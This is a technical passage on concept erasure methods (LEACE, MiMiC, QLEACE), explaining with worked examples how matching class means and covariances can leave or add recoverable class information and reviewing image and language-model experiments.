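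As with linear erasure, the guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. Generalizing to new data is harder here, because there are far more covariances than means to estimate. The guarantee also doesn't cover probes of degree three or higher.

### A class that depends on a product of three coordinates

Let a representation have three coordinates, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the class be their product. Each class then consists of four equally likely points:

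| Class $+1$ | $q(x)$ | Class $-1$ | $q(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | 7 | $(-1, -1, -1)$ | 1 |
| $(1, -1, -1)$ | −1 | $(-1, 1, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(-1, 1, -1)$ | −1 | $(1, -1, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(-1, -1, 1)$ | −1 | $(1, 1, -1)$ | 1 |

(The columns for $q$ are used below.) In both classes every coordinate is positive half the time, so both means are zero. The product of any two coordinates equals the third coordinate in class $+1$ and its negative in class $-1$, so the product also averages zero. Both covariance matrices are therefore the identity. MiMiC and QLEACE change nothing here, and no quadratic probe has a lower loss than a constant guess. The cubic function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ still equals the class label at every point.

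The classes are also far apart in Wasserstein distance. Moving a point from one class to the other means flipping an odd number of coordinates, and each flip adds $2^2 = 4$ to the squared distance. Flipping the first coordinate of every point turns one class into the other, so the squared Wasserstein distance is exactly 4, which is more than the total variance of either class (3). The Gaussian formula for this distance gives zero because it uses only the means and covariances, which are equal.

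Any two of the three coordinates take their four possible combinations equally often in both classes, so a probe given only two coordinates does no better than chance, however flexible it is. Only all three coordinates together carry information about the class.

Even a quadratic function can be useful in this example. Consider

$$q(x) = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_3 + x_2 x_3.$$

The table gives the quadratic function's values. Their average is 1 in both classes, as the theorem requires, but the function is negative for three of the four points in class $+1$ and positive everywhere else. The rule "negative means class $+1$" is therefore right for seven of the eight points (87.5%). An adversary could find this rule by searching directly for the most accurate quadratic rule, but a quadratic probe trained with cross-entropy would not, because its loss is lowest when it makes the same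 prediction for every point.

### Average distances and near neighbours

Singh and colleagues proved a second guarantee for MiMiC, which concerns clustering. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg had pointed out that representations can still cluster by gender after an edit that stops linear classifiers. They called this bias by neighbors. Singh and colleagues define an average version of it. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from the source class and $Y$ an independent draw from the target class. The expected bias by neighbors is

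$$\mathcal{B} = \Big|\; \mathbb{E}\|X - X'\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|X - Y\|^2 \;\Big|.$$

It compares the average squared distance between two members of the source class with that between a member of the source class and a member of the target class. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|X - X'\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|X - Y\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma') + \|m - m'\|^2.$$

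If the means and covariances are equal, both averages are $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and $\mathcal{B}$ is zero, whatever the distributions look like.

The higher moments drop out because a squared distance is a quadratic function of the coordinates. The calculation depends on the covariance matrix only through its trace, so matching the means alone would bring $\mathcal{B}$ to zero for two classes with the same total variance, even if one class varied mostly in directions where the other hardly varied.

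Averages over all pairs are also a poor guide to which points are closest together. In the example with three signs, a point in class $+1$ is at squared distance 0 from its own position and 8 from the other three positions in its class, which averages to 6. It is at squared distance 4 from three of the positions in class $-1$ and 12 from the fourth, which also averages to 6. If we draw a large sample and add a little noise, each of the eight positions becomes a tight cloud. A point's nearest neighbours then all come from its own cloud and share its class, so a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label is always right, even though $\mathcal{B}$ is still zero.

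Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the local neighbourhood structure may still encode bias, and they measured the neighbours of real biographies separately.

### Two peaks instead of one

Two classes can have the same mean and variance in a coordinate but differently shaped distributions. Suppose the coordinate has a standard Gaussian distribution in one class. In the other class, it comes half the time from a Gaussian centred at 0.9 and half the time from one centred at −0.9, each with variance 0.19. The mean is 0 in both classes. The separation of the two centres adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the second class's variance, so the total variance is also 1 in both classes.

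Both distributions are symmetric, so their third moments are zero. The first difference appears at order four. The fourth moment of the two-peaked class is

$$0.9^4 + 6 \cdot 0.9^2 \cdot 0.19 + 3 \cdot 0.19^2 \approx 1.69,$$

while that of the standard Gaussian is 3. In this case even matching three moments would leave the classes as they are. By the converse of the theorem, a probe that includes $x^4$ does beat a constant guess.

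The Gaussian has more points near zero and far from it than the two-peaked class does, so the best possible classifier chooses the two-peaked class when $|x|$ is between about 0.56 and 1.66. If the classes are equally common, this classifier is right 63% of the time. That is a modest advantage over guessing, but it uses only one of a representation's hundreds of coordinates.

### Small differences in many coordinates

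The effect of dimension is easiest to calculate when all coordinates are independent. Suppose every coordinate is uniform on $[-\sqrt{3}, \sqrt{3}]$ in one class and standard Gaussian in the other. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so both classes have identity covariance. The best accuracy from a single coordinate is about 60%.

A uniform coordinate never lies beyond $\pm\sqrt{3}$, whereas a Gaussian one does so 8.3% of the time. Consider the rule "any coordinate beyond $\sqrt{3}$ in absolute value means Gaussian". It makes a mistake only when all $d$ coordinates of a Gaussian vector happen to stay inside the range. With equally common classes, its accuracy is

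$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.917)^d.$$

This gives 54% with one coordinate, 79% with 10 and over 99.9% with 100.

The two classes are nevertheless close under optimal transport, with a squared Wasserstein distance of about 0.046 per coordinate, compared with a variance of 1. So an edit can bring two classes close by the measure these methods minimize and still leave a simple rule that separates them almost perfectly.

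The rule depends on using the right coordinates. Applying the same random rotation to both classes makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of many old ones. In high dimensions such sums are nearly Gaussian, so the sharp edges of the uniform class no longer show in any single coordinate. The classes remain exactly as distinguishable, but a probe has to find the original directions first.

### How hard the remaining difference is to learn

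Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, studied how much data this search takes. Their task is a version of the two-peaked example in $d$ dimensions. One class is standard Gaussian. The other differs only along one hidden direction, where it has two peaks and is rescaled so that the covariance is again the identity.

A number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough in principle to detect the difference, for instance by testing every candidate direction, but that takes exponentially long. Székely and colleagues show that algorithms with a practical running time need on the order of $d^2$ examples, assuming a widely used but unproved conjecture. If the hidden direction is instead visible in the covariance, order $d$ is enough for practical algorithms too. The researchers attribute the extra difficulty to the rescaling, which removes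 everything a quadratic function could use.

In this model, equalizing the covariances leaves the class learnable but raises the amount of data needed to learn it from order $d$ to order $d^2$. For BERT's 768 dimensions, $d^2$ is about 590,000, more than the 399,423 biographies in the version of Bias in Bios described earlier. This comparison is rough because the result gives a rate of growth, not a precise threshold. Still, if a probe stays at chance on matched representations, it may have had too few examples.

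The type of probe also matters. Székely and colleagues trained neural networks with one hidden layer on this task, with the peaks at about ±0.95. With on the order of $d^2$ examples, the networks learned to separate the classes, and some of their hidden units aligned with the special direction. A random-features model, which has the same architecture but trains only the output layer, stayed at chance. With that much data, this nonlinear model is no stronger than a quadratic probe, because it can learn only a quadratic approximation of the right answer. The best quadratic approximation here is a constant.

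They found a similar gap when networks had to distinguish artificial one-dimensional "images" containing sharp edges from Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance. Networks that could adapt their first layer succeeded, but the one whose first layer changed least failed even with 1,000 examples per pixel in each class.

How long a probe is trained may matter too. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, trained small networks to tell standard Gaussian data from data whose skewness and kurtosis they could adjust. To see which statistics the networks were using, they tested the networks on a substitute dataset, in which Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance replaced the non-Gaussian class. The networks relied on means and covariances first and learned to use higher-order differences later. Stopping a probe's training early could therefore make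 the edit look more effective than it is.

### When matching leaves nothing behind

Gaussian classes become identical once their means and covariances agree. The same happens for other shapes if one class is a suitably stretched copy of the other. Suppose the target class has the same distribution as

$$m' + A(X - m),$$

where $X$ is a draw from the source class and $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The covariances then satisfy $A\Sigma A = \Sigma'$. The MiMiC matrix is the only one of this kind that solves that equation, so MiMiC recovers $A$ from the covariances alone and moves the source class exactly onto the target, however many peaks or heavy tails the two share.

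With two classes, QLEACE succeeds under the same condition. If the target class makes up a share $t$ of the data, QLEACE multiplies the centred source class by $(1 - t)I + tA$ and the centred target class by $(1 - t)A^{-1} + tI$. A target vector is $A$ times a source vector, up to the shift, and

$$\big((1 - t)A^{-1} + tI\big)A = (1 - t)I + tA,$$

so both classes end up with the same distribution.

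The requirement that $A$ be symmetric excludes rotations. Suppose one class is uniform on a square and the other is uniform on the same square turned by 45 degrees about its centre. Each class is an affine image of the other, and their means and covariance matrices are equal, so matching leaves both unchanged. But the corners of each square extend beyond the sides of the other. A classifier that labels points in these corners correctly and guesses elsewhere is right about 59% of the time.

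### How far real activations are from Gaussian

Much of the recent evidence on the shape of activations comes from work on quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and has to cope with extreme values. The erasure theorem concerns how representations are distributed across inputs within each class, but many of the quantization measurements compare the coordinates within one vector or pool all inputs together.

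Some evidence supports the Gaussian assumption. *Expected Attention* (2025), which describes a method for reducing the memory that language models need for long texts, examined the hidden states entering the feed-forward layers of several models. The distributions of these states mostly had a single peak and were approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers.

A formal test gave a less favourable result. *RDQ* (2026) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the residual stream of Llama-3-8B, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, has a Gaussian distribution. It reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed and that the distribution in one of them had two peaks. (The paper also lists six layers that passed, so one of the two counts is wrong.) The test doesn't measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian, and in a large sample even a tiny departure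 is enough to fail it.

Separate peaks or clusters in pooled data don't show whether matching means and covariances will fail. Two Gaussian classes with different means can also produce two peaks when pooled, and matching would then remove the class completely. Abdullaev and colleagues plot last-token activations from two language models, coloured by cluster. The plots make clustering plausible, but the colours come from k-means, which divides any dataset into as many clusters as the user requests.

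The evidence for heavy tails is stronger, though it varies with the part of the network. The usual measure is excess kurtosis, which is the fourth moment of a variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavy tails. In a small transformer partway through training, *Sliding Networks* (2026) found excess kurtosis between 29 and 79 inside the first block's feed-forward layer, before the nonlinearity. In the residual stream after the same block, a typical value was −0.1. These figures describe the spread of coordinates within single vectors, so they do not show how any one coordinate varies across inputs. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measured each coordinate across tokens and found higher kurtosis in early layers than in deep ones.

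*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proposes how such departures arise and persist. Nonlinearities continually produce non-Gaussian values. Multiplying by a dense weight matrix averages many of these values, which pushes the result back towards a Gaussian. A residual connection bypasses this averaging and carries the earlier values forward, so departures may build up over the layers. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared a standard transformer with several alternatives to its attention mechanism. The alternatives had lighter tails on average, as measured by kurtosis, but every architecture had small blocks of activations with extreme values.

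The most extreme departures from a Gaussian distribution are "massive activations", single coordinates far larger than the rest of their vector. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for coordinates that were above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector, and found them in 20 of 24 recent versions of open models. In one vector from Gemma 3 27B, the largest coordinate was 696,320 and the median size was about 31. If the coordinates were Gaussian with equal variances, a value 1,000 times the median size would lie more than 600 standard deviations from zero.

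Whether such values affect erasure depends on which vectors a researcher keeps. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes the typical case as a fixed coordinate that becomes extreme at the first token of a text. The pattern reappeared in models with 160 and 290 million parameters even after a redesign meant to make it unnecessary. Singh and colleagues used the last token's vector for GPT-2 and Llama 2, which would leave out most first-token extremes. A coordinate that is equally large for every input does not affect erasure either, because it only changes the mean.

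Coordinates can differ greatly in variance even when the distribution is Gaussian, and matching covariances handles such differences. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the most variable coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average across models, and the top five held about 19%. Variance can be much more concentrated than this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found peaks of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with very large peaks, one or two directions could account for 50% to 90% of the variance, and a few extreme inputs may then dominate the estimated covariances.

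There is evidence that image networks depend on more than the first two moments. Székely and colleagues cite an experiment by Refinetti and colleagues, who removed the higher-order structure of each class from the CIFAR-10 training images. Various networks trained on the altered images lost up to 65 percentage points of accuracy on real test images. The experiment shows how much ordinary training relies on that structure, but not how well the structure alone would separate the classes.

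None of these measurements compares the two classes of a concept after matching, so the classes may or may not still differ. Heavy tails don't prevent matching from removing the concept if they take the same form in both classes. Conversely, the class can remain fully recoverable even when every coordinate is exactly Gaussian. For example, if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the class is the sign of their product, then within each class every coordinate is standard Gaussian, every pair of coordinates is independent, and the covariance matrix is the identity. A histogram of any coordinate, or a scatter plot of any two, looks the same for both classes, but the sign of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ gives the class without error.

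## How a class-dependent edit can add information about the class

The higher-order differences between classes that remain after matching were already in the original representations. MiMiC and QLEACE can also create new ones, because they use a different formula for each class, so an edited vector depends on the input's label as well as on the original vector. A classifier that can identify which formula produced an edited vector can recover the label.

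### Edits that ignore the label

Write $X'$ for the edited representation. There are two ways to split up the information that $X$ and $X'$ together carry about the concept $Z$:

$$I(X; Z) + I(X'; Z \mid X) = I(X'; Z) + I(X; Z \mid X').$$

The last term is never negative, so

$$I(X'; Z) \le I(X; Z) + I(X'; Z \mid X).$$

Suppose the edit uses only $X$ and possibly random noise unrelated to $Z$. Then $X'$ provides no information about $Z$ beyond what $X$ provides, so the final term is zero and $I(X'; Z) \le I(X; Z)$, which is the data-processing inequality. The best possible accuracy cannot rise either, because applying the edit and then a classifier is another way of classifying $X$.

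LEACE, once fitted, is an edit of this kind, so it cannot add information about the class of a new example.

With a label-dependent map, $X' = T_Z(X)$, the final term need not be zero. Someone who knew both $x$ and $x'$ could find the class wherever the two maps differ by checking whether $x'$ equals $T_0(x)$ or $T_1(x)$. The bound then rises to $H(Z)$, which is no restriction. But a probe has access only to $X'$, and whether $X'$ alone is enough to find the class depends on the data. For two Gaussian classes it isn't, because matching makes their distributions identical.

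### One binary feature

Suppose a representation consists of a single feature that is either 0 or 1. It equals 1 with probability 0.5 in class A and 0.2 in class B, and the classes are equally common. The best classifier predicts A for a 1 and B for a 0, and is right 65% of the time.

We now rescale each class to mean 0 and variance 1. Class A has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so its values become −1 and 1. Class B has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4, so its values become −0.5 and 2. The classes no longer share any value, so a classifier can identify the class every time. The information about the class rises from 0.07 bits to 1 bit, the maximum.

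Other label-dependent edits have the same effect:

| Edit | Class A | Class B | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 65% |
| Rescaling to mean 0, variance 1 | −1, 1 | −0.5, 2 | 100% |
| Mean matching, A to B | −0.3, 0.7 | 0, 1 | 100% |
| MiMiC, A to B | −0.2, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 100% |
| QLEACE | −0.1, 0.8 | 0.125, 1.25 | 100% |
| LEACE | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% |

When the feature has one coordinate, LEACE can equalize the class means only by replacing the feature with a constant. Any other affine map that doesn't use the label would leave the means different.

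This is consistent with the theorem about quadratic probes. The rescaled values alternate between the classes along the number line: A at −1, B at −0.5, A at 1 and B at 2. Separating the classes takes three thresholds, which a cubic function can provide but a quadratic one cannot. The third moments are 0 in class A and 1.5 in class B.

The problem remains as the classes become more alike. If the two probabilities were 0.50 and 0.49, the best accuracy before the edit would be 50.5%. Mean matching would shift one class by just 0.01, and the classes would again have no value in common. A probe would need finer resolution to use such a small gap, but the information would be there unless the probabilities were exactly equal.

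### Leakage from removing confounds

Medical researchers have run into the same problem with tabular data. They often want a prediction that does not depend on a property such as age or depression, which they call a confound. The standard remedy is to regress each feature on the confound and keep the residuals. For a binary confound, this subtracts the group mean from each feature, which is a form of mean matching.

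Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, studied an extreme case in which the confound is the label to be predicted. In one test, they trained a two-level decision tree on bank customer records and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Removing the confound raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.98, although the median correlation between an edited feature and its original was 0.99. Across ten benchmark datasets, the removal improved decision trees on eight, random forests and small neural networks on seven each, and support vector machines on five. Logistic regression got worse, as the equal-means theorem would suggest.

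If a label becomes easier to predict after an edit, the edit may have added information about the label or removed noise that was hiding a real signal. To separate these explanations, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature across customers, which destroys any relation to the label, and then applied the same removal. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features before the removal and 0.99 after it, so all of that accuracy must come from the edit. Shuffled features still have slightly different group means by chance, and subtracting those means marks every value with its group.

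In their simulations, a binary feature caused no leakage when it was exactly balanced between the classes. When two of its values were swapped in each fold of the data, which made the balance slightly uneven, the removal raised the AUC from 0.52 to 1.00. Rounding can also cause leakage. A continuous feature unrelated to the target still did not predict it after the removal, but the same feature rounded to one digit became a good predictor.

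Features with many distinct values can also leak if their distributions are far from Gaussian. When one class has two peaks and the other has a single narrow one, equalizing the means can move the narrow peak into the gap between the other two. Hamdan and colleagues found this pattern in a simplified dataset of house prices. The shuffling test can miss this leakage because shuffling also destroys the distribution shapes that cause it. In one simulation, the test detected no leakage until they shuffled within each group instead of across the whole dataset.

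In their clinical example, they tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. Removing depression scores from the features raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.91, and shuffled features reached 0.84 after the same step. Much of the 0.91 could reflect depression, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, so a clinic could have mistaken the result for a success. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a milder case, in which predictions of cognitive test scores were slightly better when researchers removed age, sex and education from the data. The researchers attributed this to the same kind of leakage, but the differences were small and could also have come from signal that the removal revealed.

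### When a classifier guesses the class

When a classifier guesses the class, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments on biographies, the guess and the edit together are a function of the representation alone. The data-processing inequality therefore applies again, except perhaps to the classifier's training examples, whose labels it may have memorized.

In the binary example, the best guess is A for every 1 and B for every 0. Rescaling by the guessed class leaves every 1 at 1 and turns every 0 into −0.5, whatever its true class. This neither adds nor removes information about the class, so the best accuracy stays at 65%. However, rescaling by the guessed class doesn't guarantee that the class means match. Here they are 0.25 and −0.2, so even a linear probe beats a constant guess.

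A more accurate guess of the class brings the moments closer together, but it is only possible if the class can already be predicted from the representation. A nonlinear probe predicted gender from the BERT biographies with 99.4% accuracy, so the true label could add at most about 0.05 bits to what the vectors already contain. The label could add much more information about a concept that the representation barely encodes.

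EleutherAI derived a version of LEACE that replaces the unknown label with its expected value given the representation, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X = x]$:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma_{XZ}\, \Sigma_{ff}^{+}\, \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between representation and label, and $\Sigma_{ff}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the covariance of $f(X)$. Because $f(X)$ varies less than the label itself, the formula makes a larger correction for each unit of difference. It equalizes the means exactly and cannot add information, but it requires a good estimate of $f$, which is hard to get in high dimensions. The nonlinear eraser of Simai and colleagues avoids the problem because the encoder that produces the erased vector receives only the original vector, and the label goes to a separate decoder.

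### Pixels in a box and vectors on a sphere

Image values are bounded, as in the binary example. A pixel coordinate lies between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 255, so all images with $d$ coordinates lie in a $d$-dimensional cube. An affine map turns the cube into a parallelepiped, a box with slanted sides. QLEACE uses a different map for each class, so each class gets a different box. Quirke and Belrose suggest that a sufficiently expressive network can learn to tell the boxes apart.

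Suppose a coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.5 in each of two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the first and 0.2 in the second. QLEACE changes both standard deviations to 0.25. Values in the first class now lie between 0.083 and 0.917, while those in the second can range from −0.125 to 1.125. Any value outside the narrower range must come from the second class. If the coordinate is a pixel's brightness, pure black (0) and pure white (1), which are common in photographs, end up at different values in the two classes.

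An image with thousands of coordinates falls outside the other class's box if it exceeds the box's limits in just one direction. Pixel values in digital images are also whole numbers, so each map sends them to a different grid of points, much as the binary feature went to −1 and 1 in one class and to −0.5 and 2 in the other. Quirke and Belrose did not test which of these traces, if any, their networks used.

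Some language models, such as Llama, rescale each activation vector to a fixed length at several points, then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. Right after the rescaling, the vectors of both classes lie on one sphere. If we applied MiMiC there, it would leave the target class on the sphere and move the source class onto an ellipsoid. The average squared length would be equal in both classes, because it depends only on means and covariances. But every target vector would have exactly that squared length, and most source vectors would not. If the map stretched the sphere only a little, a probe would have to measure length very precisely to tell the classes apart this way.

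### Two alternatives to QLEACE

To avoid adding information, Quirke and Belrose also devised ALF-QLEACE (for "approximate label-free"), an eraser that applies the same edit to every example, whatever its class. It first applies LEACE to equalize the class means. It then finds the direction in which any class covariance $\Sigma_k$ differs most from the average covariance $\bar\Sigma$. This is the leading singular vector of $\Sigma_k - \bar\Sigma$ for the class with the largest leading singular value. The eraser projects that direction out of every example, then recomputes the covariances and repeats the search and projection.

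Deleting directions leaves covariance differences in all the directions that are kept, and it removes all the information in the deleted ones, whether or not that information is related to the class. In the earlier example, the classes have covariances $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$. Their average is $\mathrm{diag}(2.5, 2.5)$, and each class differs from it by 1.5 in both coordinates. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the classes with variances of 1 and 4 in the second. Deleting both coordinates removes the difference between the classes but leaves no data.

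*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), a later method, takes a similar step. After applying LEACE, it deletes the two directions in which the covariances of two classes differ most, then uses a nonlinear eraser for the rest.

The other alternative edits the dataset directly. Quirke and Belrose started from the original images and used an optimizer to adjust the pixels. The objective penalized differences between each class's mean and covariance and the overall mean and covariance, as well as distance from the original images. They wrote each pixel as a sigmoid function to keep it between 0 and 255. The resulting images are easy to recognize, whereas QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE make images harder to recognize.

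Gradient-based editing does not produce a map that can be applied to new images, and it may leave some quadratic information behind. It also uses the labels, since each image moves according to the statistics of its class, so the data-processing inequality does not rule out the edit adding information about the class. However, the method keeps all pixels in the same range, which prevents each class from having a separate box and may be why it behaved better than QLEACE.

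### Description length

Final accuracy is a crude way to compare these edits, because a network may reach the same accuracy on two datasets but need ten times as many examples on one. Quirke and Belrose therefore measured description length, which Voita and Titov (2020) proposed for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Description length reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final result.

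*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If their shared model gives a label probability $p$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. With ten equally likely classes, each label takes about 3.3 bits. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the label takes only about 0.01 bits.

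Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them retrain the model on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If the blocks end at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$ and there are $K$ classes, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1}, \dots, x_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters after training on the first $t_i$ examples. The total is small if the model learns the labels from few examples. Equivalently, it is the area under a curve that plots the loss on held-out data against the size of the training set, which is how Quirke and Belrose describe it. An edit that hides the class should increase it.

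### Training image networks on edited data

EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* (2023) reported an early case of this problem with mean matching. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data shifted to match the class means often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI called this backfiring and attributed it to the shift's dependence on the label. The problem can therefore occur without covariance matching.

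Quirke and Belrose followed this up with a much larger set of experiments to find out whether networks could still learn once means and covariances were uninformative. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn from these first. They used three small-image datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFARNet, and Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which consists of photographed digits. The concept to erase was the image's class, such as "ship".

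On all three datasets they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no built-in knowledge of the layout of an image, and LeNets, an early type of convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they added two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2. They varied width and depth and averaged over five random seeds. The following description lengths are for CIFAR-10 after they had rescaled each pixel coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset:

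| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE worked as intended on MLPs, raising the description length by 60%, against 19% for LEACE. The reported spread between seeds was 0.00, as one would expect if the MLPs never did better than a constant guess. The class also became much harder for LeNets to learn. For ConvNeXt, the same edit cut the description length by two thirds, so the images without any quadratic information about the class were by far the easiest to learn from.

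The training curves suggest that ConvNeXt and Swin networks needed time to learn the new signal. In the early epochs (passes through the training data), QLEACE slowed learning more than any other edit. After about 16 epochs, the loss fell sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. QLEACE would have looked like the most effective eraser if the evaluation had stopped after ten epochs.

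Final loss and description length can disagree, so one measure is not enough. Swin's final loss was lower on QLEACE data than on unedited data, but its description length was higher (9.08 against 8.18 in the table). Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the long initial phase in which the loss stayed high.

Backfiring doesn't require a modern architecture. It occurred on CIFARNet in all MLPs with two or three layers. The paper's abstract says that QLEACE consistently slows learning in feedforward networks, which fits the results on CIFAR-10 but not those on CIFARNet. The paper reports no backfiring on SVHN. It is still unclear what determines whether a network learns to use the added signal, since MLPs did so on one photo dataset but not on another.

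A network can benefit from the added signal on held-out images only if someone has also edited those images using their true labels. Labels are usually missing in deployment, so the danger there is limited. The problem still matters for research on labelled datasets, where a label-dependent edit is easy to apply and a probe's score on the edited data may be the main result.

The drop from 5.09 to 1.67 may have occurred because QLEACE gave the network a much simpler way to predict the class, rather than because the edit added information in Shannon's sense. The unedited images may already determine the class almost completely, at least for a human viewer, which would leave little information for the edit to add. The shuffling test of Hamdan and colleagues could help here. One could assign random labels to the images, fit QLEACE to those labels, and see whether a network learns them from the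 edited data. Quirke and Belrose report no such control.

### Which methods backfired

Quirke and Belrose give two accounts of how widespread backfiring was. In their conclusion, they refer to backfiring "in all of our quadratic concept erasure methods" and urge caution in using these methods. But in the results section they report that gradient-based editing increased description length for every architecture without backfiring, and in an earlier section they say that ALF-QLEACE cannot backfire because it applies the same transformation to every example.

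For gradient-based editing, the table supports the results section, since all four description lengths are higher than for unedited data. ALF-QLEACE is less clear. According to the text, it slightly increased description length for all architectures, but in the table ConvNeXt learned slightly faster after the edit, with a description length of 4.92 against 5.09 for unedited data. The reported uncertainties are 0.05 and 0.09, so the effect is small and could be partly noise. If backfiring means learning the class better from edited data than from the original, this would count as a mild case. The word may also be used more loosely in the conclusion, for any quadratic method that slowed learning less than LEACE did.

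The data-processing inequality limits the information in the data but not how easily a network can use it, so a label-free edit can make learning easier without violating the inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which contain the sender's plans in full but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. Decryption therefore creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features that are easier to learn from than the raw text. Both papers measure usable information with $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, the quantity that defines guardedness, so an edit that cannot add Shannon information can still weaken guardedness against a particular family of probes.

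Quirke and Belrose suspected a similar effect in ALF-QLEACE. In most of their experiments it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it begins with LEACE. They guessed that deleting the directions of highest variance partly normalizes the data, which helps training. If so, normalizing the images beforehand should remove the advantage. It did for MLPs and LeNets but not for ConvNeXt or Swin, and they call the outcome ambiguous.

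Nobody appears to have published a replication of these image experiments. A reader's comment on *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents* reports that an edit inspired by QLEACE lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acids by 2% in ESM-2, a protein language model. This suggests that the model relies on the shape of its classes, but it isn't evidence about backfiring, because no network was trained on the edited data.

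EleutherAI suspected that label-dependent edits are safest inside a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces they leave. A new probe trained on the edited representations can learn to use those traces, and some probes of language models have predicted the class more accurately after steering than before.

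## What probes recover from language models after matching

Singh and colleagues published the first tests of MiMiC on language models in 2024, with encouraging results. They measured how fairly a classifier treated two groups after the edit, how the representations clustered, and how much toxic text a model produced. In October 2026, Simai and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on matched representations and found that the probes could still largely recover the concept.

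### Gender and occupation

Singh and colleagues turned each biography in Bias in Bios into one last-layer vector from BERT, GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B. They reduced the Llama vectors from 4,096 to 768 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. A small network predicted each person's gender, and MiMiC moved the vectors that the network classified as male. They then trained a new logistic regression to predict occupation from the edited vectors.

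Their measure of bias compares how often this classifier recognizes men and women who have the same occupation $y$:

$$G_y = P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y, \text{male}) - P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y, \text{female}).$$

The table gives the root mean square of this gap over the 28 occupations, with the accuracy at predicting occupation in brackets:

| Model | Unedited | LEACE | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
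| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

MiMiC cut the gap by 40% to 58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Matching the means accounted for three quarters of the reduction for GPT-2 but little of it for BERT and Llama, where most came from matching the covariances.

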